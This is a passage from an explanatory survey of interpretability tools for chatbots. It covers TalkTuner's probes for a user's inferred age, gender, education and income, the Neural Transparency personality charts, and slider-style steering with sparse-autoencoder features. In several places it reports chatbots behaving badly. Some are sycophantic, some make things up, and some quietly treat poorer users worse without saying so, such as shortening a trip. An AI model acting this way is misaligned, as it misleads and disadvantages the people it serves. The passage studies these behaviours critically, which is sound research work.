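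### Probes trained on invented users

To train probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations in which they knew the user's attributes, so they had the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. The labels covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

For each group, a linear probe takes a reading from the activations, much as in the formality example. A logistic function then turns the reading into a confidence between 0 and 1:

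confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−reading))

A reading of 0 gives 50 percent, a reading of 2 gives 88 percent and a reading of −2 gives 12 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on activations from different points in the text. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the activations at its end, where the model is about to name an age. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to reply.

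The reading probes were better at identifying the user's group, with 94 to 98 percent accuracy on the invented conversations, compared with 91 to 96 percent for the control probes. But the control probes were better for steering. To steer toward a group, the system shifts the model's activations at several layers in the direction given by the probe's weights for that group. When Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions per attribute, the answers changed as intended 93 to 100 percent of the time with the control probes and 80 to 93 percent of the time with the reading probes.

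The added sentence probably explains the difference. The activations at the end of "I think the age of this user is" have to prepare the model to say "young" or "old", so a direction found there may have more to do with naming an age than with adapting advice to it. The control probes were trained on activations from the point where the model starts its reply, which is also where steering has to work. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a probe that reads an attribute well isn't necessarily good for steering it. TalkTuner's display and controls also use different directions, so an accurate bar doesn't show that the matching control works.

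### How much the accuracy scores prove

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether an accuracy of 98 percent is strong evidence that the chatbot has a user model. To see how well the same attributes could be guessed without looking inside the model, he trained a simple classifier on the released conversations, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
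|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the classifier that used only the wording, and every control probe scored below it. The classifier did about as well when it had only the invented users' side of the conversation, so the clues were in what those users wrote. Some of the clues came from the writing style of the language model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent for the three attributes he could test this way.

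The accuracy scores therefore can't establish that the chatbot has a user model. Garg points out that they can't rule one out either, because the conversations were meant to reveal the user's attribute. A fair test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal it.

The steering results are better evidence that the chatbot uses this information, because pushing its activations along the control probes' directions changed its answers as intended in nearly every case. As with any steering, though, the pushes may have been stronger than anything a normal conversation produces.

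### Pinning an attribute

The dashboard shows the probes' confidence in each group as a bar and updates the bars during the conversation. If a user disagrees with a reading, or is just curious, she can pin the attribute to another value. The system then steers the chatbot toward that value, and she can regenerate the last answer to see how it changes.

Users can change one attribute, ask the same question again, and compare the answers. In one example, the chatbot offered direct flights to Hawaii, but stopped offering them when the user pinned her socioeconomic status to low. In another, a user asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary with status pinned to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days without mentioning the change.

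A user couldn't detect either change from a single answer. An eight-day plan might make her think she had mistyped, and a list of connecting flights looks complete to someone who doesn't know that direct ones exist. Pinning shows the effect of an unstated assumption. A user could get a similar comparison by typing "I don't have much money" and asking again, but a cheaper plan would then be a reasonable response to what she had told the chatbot.

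One pair of answers is still weak evidence, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently even when no setting has changed. A careful user would regenerate the answer several times at each setting. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who used the same steering method on newer models, also found that steering more strongly made the user's group more prominent in the answers until they contained nothing else. A pinned "low" may therefore be stronger than anything the chatbot would infer from a real person's messages. The Maldives example shows that the chatbot can treat a poorer user worse in this way, but not how often it does so when nobody has touched the dashboard.

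### Nineteen people and three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 participants, most of them highly educated. The participants used three versions of the chatbot: one without the dashboard, one with a dashboard that only displayed the readings, and one that also let them pin attributes. They asked it for help choosing an outfit for a party, planning a trip and making an exercise plan.

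After six turns of conversation, the displayed user model was correct about 78 percent of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on invented conversations. Real people don't write to reveal their age or income, and their first few messages may reveal very little. Even the 78 percent may overstate how well the system inferred users' attributes. Most participants were highly educated, so a display that always showed a high level of education would usually have been right on that attribute.

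Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. The size of this gap is uncertain with so few participants, but the training data gives some reason to take it seriously. Neplenbroek and colleagues object that the invented users in that data convey their attributes mostly through stereotypes produced by the language models that played them. Probes trained on such data would probably misclassify people who don't fit the stereotype, though this alone doesn't explain why they misclassified women more often than men. The display also had only two genders, so it couldn't show a non-binary user's gender correctly.

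In the questionnaires, participants liked the dashboard and valued being able to see the user model. Being able to change it gave them a greater sense of control. The effect on trust was mixed, as some participants found an accurate profile reassuring, while others became warier when they saw the chatbot's answers follow stereotypes.

Both reactions are understandable, but the loss of trust is better founded. A stereotyped answer is direct evidence about the quality of the chatbot's travel advice, whereas an accurate profile mostly shows that the system guessed correctly who the user is. A dashboard meant to improve calibration should sometimes lower trust, so the mixed result isn't a failure. To find out whether trust moved in the right direction, the researchers would have had to compare each person's trust with how well the chatbot had served them.

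### When a wrong reading is right about the model

Participants naturally checked the dashboard against the facts of their own lives, which doesn't test whether it accurately shows the chatbot's model of them. The dashboard can be wrong about a user and still show that model accurately, or the reverse.

If the dashboard shows "male" to a woman who asks what to wear to a party, and the chatbot then suggests a suit and tie, the reading is wrong about her but accurately shows the chatbot's model of her. In the study, a wrong gender reading likewise matched the chatbot's behavior. Such readings are among the most useful things the dashboard can show, because they explain a strange answer and show the user what to correct.

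The reverse case is harder to spot because the label is correct for the user. The dashboard may show "female" to a woman because the probe picked up on her wording, while the chatbot did not use her gender or modeled her as a man. She would conclude that the dashboard works, even though it misreports the chatbot's model of her. This is a realistic possibility because Garg found that wording alone was enough to match the probes' accuracy on the invented conversations.

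The 78 percent figure therefore measures how often the display was right about people, not how faithful it was to the chatbot's model of them. A perfectly faithful dashboard would score badly if the chatbot often misjudged its users. Retraining the probes to agree more closely with users' real attributes could even make the display less faithful, by hiding the chatbot's mistakes.

Users can test the dashboard's faithfulness themselves to some extent. If it labels a woman "male", she can pin "female", regenerate the answer and see whether it changes. A clear change suggests that the chatbot had not been treating her as a woman, but doesn't prove it, because the pin might have pushed an already correct assumption to an extreme, or the answer might have changed anyway. If nothing changes, gender may not affect the chatbot's answer to that question, or the control may not have worked. To tell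 which, users would need to try the same pin on a question where gender ought to matter.

### Finding a bias and predicting the next answer

The strongest evidence that people learned something from TalkTuner is that participants found biases in the chatbot's behavior by themselves, without needing to know what a probe was. Some discovered that an answer depended on the chatbot's assumption about the user, an important fact that an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

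Huang and colleagues write that the study found TalkTuner improved transparency and user experience. The improvement in user experience is well supported. Whether transparency improved depends on what the word means, because the study measured whether the system felt more transparent to participants, and nobody tested whether they could predict its responses. A person who saw the chatbot shorten a holiday from ten days to eight might conclude that it gives poorer users less of everything, but she might be wrong about exercise plans or about holidays in another country.

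A prediction test would have been easy to add. After people had used the dashboard for a while, researchers could show them a new question and the chatbot's answer, and ask what would change if they pinned a different age or income. The test should include some questions where the pin makes no difference, and others where the chatbot's response goes against stereotypes about rich and poor people, so that knowing the stereotypes isn't enough. Giving the same test to people who had used the chatbot without the dashboard would show how much the dashboard had added.

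A later experiment on a related kind of display did collect something like predictions. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants rated six of a chatbot's traits based on its instructions before talking to it, then rated them again afterward. But these were the chatbot's own traits, such as those that persona vectors measure, rather than its assumptions about the user.

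### User models in newer chatbots

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models newer than LLaMa2Chat-13B make similar inferences, using versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control separately whether the user stated an attribute and whether the topics were stereotypical. For example, a user might introduce himself as a man and then ask six questions about hobbies associated with women.

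They also trained their probes differently, using only the user's introductions. Some introductions stated the attribute, while others gave no information about it and were put in a separate category. The training data didn't include the stereotypical topics, so the probes couldn't have learned to associate those topics with a group. This removes one of the main problems with TalkTuner's data.

The topics still had a large effect. When users had not mentioned their race but discussed topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from 0 to 24.6 percent. Stating an attribute helped, but Llama's probe still showed the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations in which users had given their gender and then discussed topics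 associated with a different one.

Users would rarely have found this out by asking directly. When the simulated user asked questions such as "What is my race?", the chatbots named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of answers. Indirect questions sometimes revealed more. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote one about Korean street food and K-pop. The best argument for a display like TalkTuner's is that chatbots can act on assumptions about users that they don't state.

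Some of the probes' readings may still reflect the topic more than the user. The activations for a conversation about miso soup could resemble those for an Asian user's introduction because the model associates the two ideas, without any inference about who is typing. The festival story suggests this association can affect answers, but the probe readings often changed far more than the answers did.

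Real conversations also seem to contain weaker clues than invented ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used two collections of real conversations, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. In one test, the language model Kimi guessed people's demographics from their writing. Its F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 58.6 for gender and 33.0 for education, while random guessing would score 33.3 on each. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama mostly beat simple baselines, but only in some of the later layers. If those results carry over to a dashboard, many of its bars should be close to undecided for much of a normal conversation. An interface that always highlights the leading group would make weak guesses look more certain than they are.

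*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the set of attributes to 13, which it reads and steers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The attributes have 44 groups in total, but 3 to 6 groups, depending on the model, had too few training examples to evaluate. People in rare groups are therefore the most likely to be missing from such a display. The strength of the push also has to be tuned separately for each model. The strongest push the researchers tried was 0.8 times the typical length of the activation vector for Qwen3, but about twice the typical length for OLMo-3.

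A display may not need a fixed list of attributes. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations, and reports that this reveals information about users more accurately than asking the first model directly. A user could then ask about any assumption that worried her. But she would be reading another model's account of the activations, which might be fluent and wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces an inference about the user back to individual neurons. In one example, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model has to fill in the gender field of an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about them. Forcing the model to state a gender makes the inference easier to trace, but it raises the same doubt as TalkTuner's reading probes, because the neurons involved in naming a gender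 may not be the ones that shape ordinary advice.

### Discomfort, privacy and the limits of separate controls

Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study found it uncomfortable to see that a chatbot was profiling them. The chatbot makes these inferences whether or not the dashboard shows them, so a user unsettled by the display has learned something true and may sensibly respond by sharing less. But discomfort could also come from a false belief, such as that the chatbot had looked up the user's records or was consciously judging them. Huang and colleagues warn that describing activations as what a model "believes" or "wants" encourages people to see intentions in statistical structure. It is not yet known whether more technical wording would prevent this.

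Neplenbroek and colleagues found that steering chatbots toward the "no information" category mostly failed to stop them from making assumptions about the user. On indirect questions, the chatbots mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Steering toward an attribute that the user had stated worked much better. By the end of the conversation, the model rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77 percent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. With current methods, then, a user may be able to correct a chatbot's assumption only by giving it the right answer, which she may have wanted to keep private.

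TalkTuner also treats its four attributes as independent, giving each its own bar and control, but they are correlated in people. Few children have a college degree, for example, and income tends to vary with education. If the chatbot's activations reflect such patterns, pinning one attribute will also shift others, just as a slider for glasses can make a face look older. A user who pins "older adult" and gets cheaper suggestions might conclude that the chatbot is biased by age, when pinning age had also lowered her apparent income. Checking whether the other bars move would help, but it isn't a reliable test, because the bars and controls use different directions. Separate bars also can't show how attributes combine. A chatbot might treat older women differently from both older men and younger women, and a user who changed one attribute at a time could easily miss this.

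Showing people a chatbot's model of them also creates a privacy problem. The probes turn inferences spread over thousands of activations into labeled entries that a company could store. *DAIQ* (2025), which studies the demographics that language models infer from users' questions, warns that once a system outputs such attributes, other software may record or act on them. Users could end up with profiles that they can't inspect, correct or opt out of. Huang and colleagues raise the same concern about Latent Mirror, an imagined successor to TalkTuner that would draw on months or years of interactions. In their example, a user notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks, and traces this to an illness it inferred from a symptom she mentioned once. She could then suppress the inference, but a company with the same tool could use it to target her with advertising.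 They therefore argue that people should have the right to see, correct and erase these representations. A pin in TalkTuner corrects the chatbot's behavior but would not by itself erase a reading that the provider had already stored.

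## Neural Transparency: predicted traits shown while a chatbot is designed

Neural Transparency, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, profiles a chatbot before anyone has talked to it, whereas TalkTuner profiles the user. The tool is for people who make their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a language model reads before a conversation begins. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) warn in *Neural Transparency* that even an instruction to be supportive can make a chatbot sycophantic, so that it never challenges a harmful idea.

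The user writes a system prompt, clicks a button and sees a chart of predicted traits. If she doesn't like the predictions, she can reword the prompt and check again. Unlike TalkTuner, which lets users pin an attribute, the interface doesn't let her set a trait directly, so it is exploratory. To make the chatbot less sycophantic, for example, she has to guess which wording will work.

### From opposite prompts to a score

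The chart relies on persona vectors, which are directions that represent personality traits. Karny and colleagues made eight, for empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and toxicity.

For empathy, the researchers had the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. Haiku also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. The chatbot's model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 responses. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the empathy in each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't show what the prompt asked for. They then averaged the activations separately for the remaining compassionate and detached responses, and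 subtracted one average from the other.

If the compassionate responses average (4, 6) and the detached ones (1, 2), the persona vector is b = (3, 4), and its length ‖b‖ is 5. To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activations a at the prompt's last token (a word or part of one) and calculates

s = a · b ÷ ‖b‖

With a = (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.0. This is the same calculation as the formality reading, since dividing b by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), but the researchers found the direction differently. A persona vector needs less data than a probe and no classifier.

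The vector comes from activations recorded while the model was writing responses, but the score uses activations from when the model finishes reading its instructions. A direction that captures empathetic writing may work less well at that point, so the scores needed testing.

For the test, Haiku wrote 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. Karny and colleagues calculated the scores at every layer of the model and chose layer 20, where the scores followed the requested levels most closely on average. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the requested level. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the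 same prompts to choose the layer and to test it.

Two of the three traits that matter most for safety are among those with weaker scores. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, and that the model's refusals left fewer usable examples of unsafe traits. A more basic problem with predicting hallucination from instructions is that chatbots make things up without being asked. Even an R² of 0.90 would show only that the score follows what a prompt requests, because the test didn't compare the scores with what the chatbot went on to say.

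### What a wedge on the chart means

Raw scores for different traits have different ranges, so the tool rescales them. Haiku wrote 50 prompts per trait, half pushing the trait as far as possible and half pushing its opposite. The tool divides each positive score by the highest score from these prompts, and each negative score by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest empathy score was 4, a score of 2 becomes 0.5.

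The results appear as a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (gray). In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge, which is longer for higher scores. Opposite traits have separate wedges, so a score of −0.3 for empathy appears as 0.3 for "unempathetic" and 0 for "empathetic". Hovering over a wedge shows a short description and a percentage.

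"Empathetic, 50 percent" means that the prompt scored half as high as the most extreme prompt Haiku wrote, but a user could easily misread it to mean that half of the chatbot's replies will be empathetic. Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same. Someone who adds a sentence about humor and sees the empathy wedge shrink might conclude that jokes make a chatbot colder, even if the wedge shrank only because the prompt got longer.

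### Eighty people design a companion

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to create a chatbot that would offer emotional support in difficult times. After writing a system prompt, each participant predicted the chatbot's level on all eight traits. Then 42 of them saw the sunburst, and the other 38 saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could go back to change the prompt.

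The participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. The 15 traits are the two ends of each scale, except "toxic", which no prompt activated. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. There were fewer separate errors than the count suggests, because each person gave only eight ratings, one per scale. If someone's rating was too far toward humor, the study counted it as two errors, one for humor and one for seriousness.

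Predictions and scores were nevertheless positively correlated on all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people had a fair idea of which prompts would score higher. They were wrong about the level, which depends on how the raw scores are rescaled. Suppose a participant rates her chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy, which is 0.8 of the way from the neutral midpoint to the top. If her prompt has a raw score of 2 and Haiku's most extreme prompt scored 4, the chart shows 0.5 and she has overestimated. If Haiku's most extreme prompt had scored only 2.5, the chart would show 0.8 for the same chatbot, exactly matching her rating.

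The more serious problem is that the study checked people's predictions against the score instead of the chatbot's behavior. In an interview, MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn says that people incorrectly predicted their chatbot's personality on 11 of the 15 traits. But the study only measured disagreement between the predictions and the score, and for hallucination and sycophancy the error could easily have been in the score. The researchers had saved all the conversations, so independent raters could have judged how the chatbots behaved and compared those judgments with both the predictions and the scores.

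One participant informally compared the chart with the chatbot's behavior. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that these weren't a priority, and then caught the chatbot giving false information. The tool is supposed to work this way, but this was a single case involving the trait with the weakest validation, so it could be a coincidence.

The study also can't show whether the sunburst made anyone's predictions more accurate. Participants predicted the traits only once, before the chart appeared, so the 11 errors describe what people believed without the tool. After the chat, participants rated how well they could predict unintended behavior, and the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly, but these ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy.

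### Why didn't people change their prompts?

Participants who saw the sunburst wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt, compared with 1.58 in the other group (p = 0.78). The two groups' finished chatbots also scored similarly on every trait. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, because most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that one short session gave people little time to learn how to use the chart.

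The design of the tool may also have contributed. The sunburst can show that a chatbot is likely to flatter its user, but not which phrase in the prompt is responsible. One participant found that changing the prompt altered the character more than expected and that small adjustments were hard to make. Karny and colleagues propose that future versions highlight the influential words or let users steer the traits directly.

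The low number of revisions also limits what people could have learned. An average of 1.64 versions means that at least a third of the group never revised the prompt and never saw how a change would affect the chart. Each chart describes only one prompt, so a user has to compare several charts to learn how wording affects a trait.

### More trust in the same chatbots

After the chat, participants who had seen the sunburst rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues describe this as a significant increase in trust, but their other results weaken that claim. The sunburst group had reported somewhat more trust before seeing the chart, though not significantly more (p = 0.19), and the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The difference in final ratings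 was also the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons, and about one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance when there is no real effect.

If the sunburst did raise trust, that isn't clearly a benefit. The two groups had made similar chatbots, so better chatbots don't explain the extra trust. And if people underestimate sycophancy, as the scores suggest, an effective display should have made many of them warier. Karny and colleagues argue that the chart built trust by showing people measurable evidence of their prompt's effect, without inflating their confidence that they could predict the chatbot's behavior. They may be right, but such trust is justified only to the extent that the measurements are accurate.

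Participants also liked the sunburst, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. In an experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, so these ratings don't show that the scores were informative. A third group with a sunburst of random values would have helped separate the chart's appeal from the value of its contents. Huang and colleagues write that earlier kinds of explanation have often affected users' trust but done very little to calibrate it or reduce over-reliance.

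### The follow-up: a chart that changes during the conversation

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, fixed the timing problem by collecting ratings while the chart was available. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The new score also divides by the length of a, which makes it the cosine of the angle between a and b. In the example above, it would be 10 ÷ (2.24 × 5) = 0.89. With more responses for the difficult traits, R² reached at least 0.90 for all six, but the test was again whether scores followed the intensity a prompt requested.

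This time, the 246 participants used system prompts supplied by the researchers instead of designing their own chatbots. Each person did two sessions, one with a prompt describing an obedient assistant and one with a prompt describing a bold role-player. In each session, they read the prompt, rated the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people still had none, 85 saw a fixed sunburst chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw one that updated after every message. The updating version also plotted how each trait changed during the conversation and showed the biggest "Behavioral Swing" after each turn.

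The main measure was the typical gap between a person's ratings and the scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Without a chart, the gap was about 0.6 to 0.7. The table gives the effects in the second session in standard deviations, where negative numbers mean smaller gaps.

| Comparison | Either chart against none | Updating chart against fixed chart |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the chat, against the starting score | −0.49 | Not significant |
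| Rating after the chat, against the average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Rating after the chat, against the final score | −0.35 | Not significant |
| Choosing the correct side of each scale | Not significant | Not significant |

These improvements in agreement with the scores are modest but real. Seeing a chart helped participants judge the conversation as a whole mainly in the role-play sessions, where the chatbot's scores varied more. But the sunburst was beside the form when participants gave their first ratings, so the largest effect in the table may show little more than their ability to read the chart.

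The last row is harder to explain. People may have learned from the charts to give less extreme ratings without changing their minds about what the chatbot was like. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.1 on the sycophantic side and a participant rates it 0.7 on the honest side, a gap of 0.8. If she lowers her rating to 0.2 because the chart's wedges are short, the gap falls to 0.3, but she still thinks the chatbot is honest.

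In the first session, people chose the same side as the score only about 52 percent of the time, even after talking to the chatbot for ten minutes. Karny and colleagues conclude that users are badly calibrated. That seems surprising for traits such as toxic versus respectful, which most people can recognize in a conversation. Participants' ratings were also further from the starting scores after the chat than before it. The conversation may have misled people, or they may have judged the chatbot's behavior reasonably well and the scores may have been a poor measure of it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it judged people's accuracy against the scores on the chart.

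The results on confidence are more encouraging than the first study's. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot (up 0.41 points out of 7) and trusted it more (up 0.27), though their ratings had not become more accurate. Neither measure rose significantly among people with a chart. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the charts reduced overconfidence, though a significant rise in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the groups' changes.

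Testing whether the charts build lasting intuitions would require a third session without them. Participants could read a new system prompt and predict how the chatbot will respond to a user with a bad business idea, and independent raters could judge its actual replies. If the charts build lasting intuitions, people who practiced with them should predict better than those who didn't. Letting some of them edit prompts during practice would also show whether people learn anything from the original design task that they don't learn from a finished prompt.

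Pataranutaporn told MIT that such displays could become as common as nutrition labels. Inspectors can check a nutrition label by analyzing the food, and a personality chart would need a similar check against the chatbot's replies. The follow-up paper warns that a provider could quietly lower the sycophancy shown on the chart to make its product look safer. A user who had learned to judge the chatbot by its chart would have no reason to notice.

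## Feature steering: sliders on concepts inside language models

A user who found her chatbot too sycophantic on the personality chart had to guess which words in her prompt to change. Feature steering would give her a slider for sycophancy instead. The sliders come from a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that splits a language model's activations into thousands or millions of features, each with its own direction and usually a short label. The method became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of its chatbot Claude online for 24 hours with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. The chatbot kept bringing up the bridge whatever people asked, and sometimes claimed to be the bridge.

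### How an autoencoder makes the sliders

An autoencoder learns to rebuild its own input. The sparse kind takes the activations x at one layer of a language model and computes an activation for each of its features. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results. Training adjusts it to make this sum as small as possible:

(distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ × (number of active features)

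λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Suppose the layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x = (1.8, 2.4) perfectly as 1.8 × (1, 0) + 2.4 × (0, 1), which takes two active features and costs 2λ. It could also use 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which takes one and costs λ, so training favors the second solution. Researchers hope that this pressure produces features that each stand for one recognizable thing, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

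The features are not guaranteed to cover everything. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and the company thought even this set was far from complete.

The features also come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can check the label by giving it to a language model with some other texts and asking the model to predict, without seeing the activations, which of them activate the feature. Ronge and colleagues note that both steps deal only with what activates the feature, not with how it affects the model's output, which is what someone moving a slider wants to know.

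Most sliders add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, as the formality slider did. Anthropic's demo used a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. Clamping a feature with direction d to 10 adds 7 × d where the feature's activation is already 3 and 10 × d where it is inactive, so the size of the change depends on the text. The system also adds back whatever part of x the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so no slider controls that part.

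### A session on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public website for searching the features of openly available models and steering with them. Suppose a user wants to repeat the bridge demo with the Eiffel Tower, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. She finds Eiffel Tower features in every layer that has a published autoencoder, from layer 3 to layer 27. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words in the input, and those in late layers to words the model is about to write, so she looks in the middle. Layer 15 has one clear candidate, feature 21576. The texts that activate it most are all about the Eiffel Tower, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

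She sets the strength to 8 and asks, "Who are you?" The model answers as if it were a large metal structure. At 11, it answers the same question with repetitive gibberish, so 8 looks like the right setting. Then she asks for ideas for starting a business. Now 8 has no obvious effect, and 11 gives a readable answer that clearly mentions the tower.

The same problem appears across 50 prompts and many steering strengths. Weak steering has no visible effect. The Eiffel Tower starts to appear in answers when the steering vector is about half as long as the layer's typical activation vector, but at about the same point the answers become less fluent and stop following instructions. Much stronger steering reduces the output to strings like "E E E E E". Clamping the feature and discouraging repetition both help, but steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once is only slightly better than steering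 one. The trade-off extends beyond this feature. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo et al. (2025) found that stronger steering reduced general ability with every method they tested.

Although the label in this session was accurate, the user could still have drawn a false conclusion from a single test. She might have decided that the feature has no influence on business advice if she had tried only the business question at a strength of 8, or that the feature was broken if she had tried only "Who are you?" at 11. She has to vary both the strength and the question to find out what the slider does, but she can't learn that from the slider itself.

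### Does the label predict what the slider does?

Ronge and colleagues counted a feature as representing a concept only if it activates when the concept appears in the input and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. Basic labeling and steering worked, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble telling features on similar themes apart, which is a problem for anyone whose search returns a dozen nearly identical labels. They concluded that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often isn't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

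A larger comparison comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each autoencoder two scores. The interpretability score is the share of texts for which a language model, given a feature's label, correctly predicted whether the feature would be active. The steering score comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F), and the score is

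3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency gets 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower in every line but makes no sense scores zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of autoencoders to check whether the one with the better interpretability score also steered better. They report a Kendall coefficient of 0.298, which is roughly the share of pairs where the two scores agreed minus the share where they disagreed. The scores therefore agreed for about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The link was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 features active at a time. For those with more than 500, it was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero.

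They also tried choosing features by their effect, keeping those that, when turned up, most changed the model's confidence about its next word. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 percent over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the link between steering and interpretability disappeared. The scores describe whole autoencoders, so they don't measure how often an individual label misleads a user. But they suggest that a tool that ranks features by how well their labels fit will often rank the wrong ones highest.

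In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels and poor selection had made the features look worse than they are. They replaced the usual labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They counted a feature as predicting a tag when it was active on a large enough share of the words in a post, and looked for features that predicted the tag accurately and missed few posts that had it. They dropped rare tags and any features that had little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 with these features came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, on the AxBench benchmark. It still did worse than prompting the model.

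This is good evidence that some features do what their labels describe. It is weaker evidence that someone using a slider will get similar results, because the researchers had two advantages that a user lacks. They generated 400 answers per feature, 20 at each of 20 strengths, to find the best setting. They also started from features that matched a tag well, whereas a user starts from a concept that may not have such a feature.

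Describing what a feature does to the output, as well as what activates it, seems to help in choosing features for steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) used both descriptions to select from 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma-2-2B, which improved steering results by 23 percent over using all the pairs. The average score for all the pairs was only 0.14 out of 2.

### Why the top examples can mislead

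The texts that activate a feature most are a small and unusual sample, so they can be misleading. The top 20 pictures for one GAN unit, for example, suggested that it responded mainly to sofas, but it was active on ceilings more often. Even a label that correctly describes the whole sample may be wrong once a user pushes the feature beyond its normal range.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give a striking example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small chatbot. The top texts for one feature were full of disclaimers of the "as an AI" kind, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Anyone turning the slider up would expect that figure to rise. At a strength of 500, the model instead began to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and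 at 1,000 the disclaimers had disappeared altogether. (The model's activation vectors are about 1,600 long on average while it reads a prompt, so neither push is enormous.)

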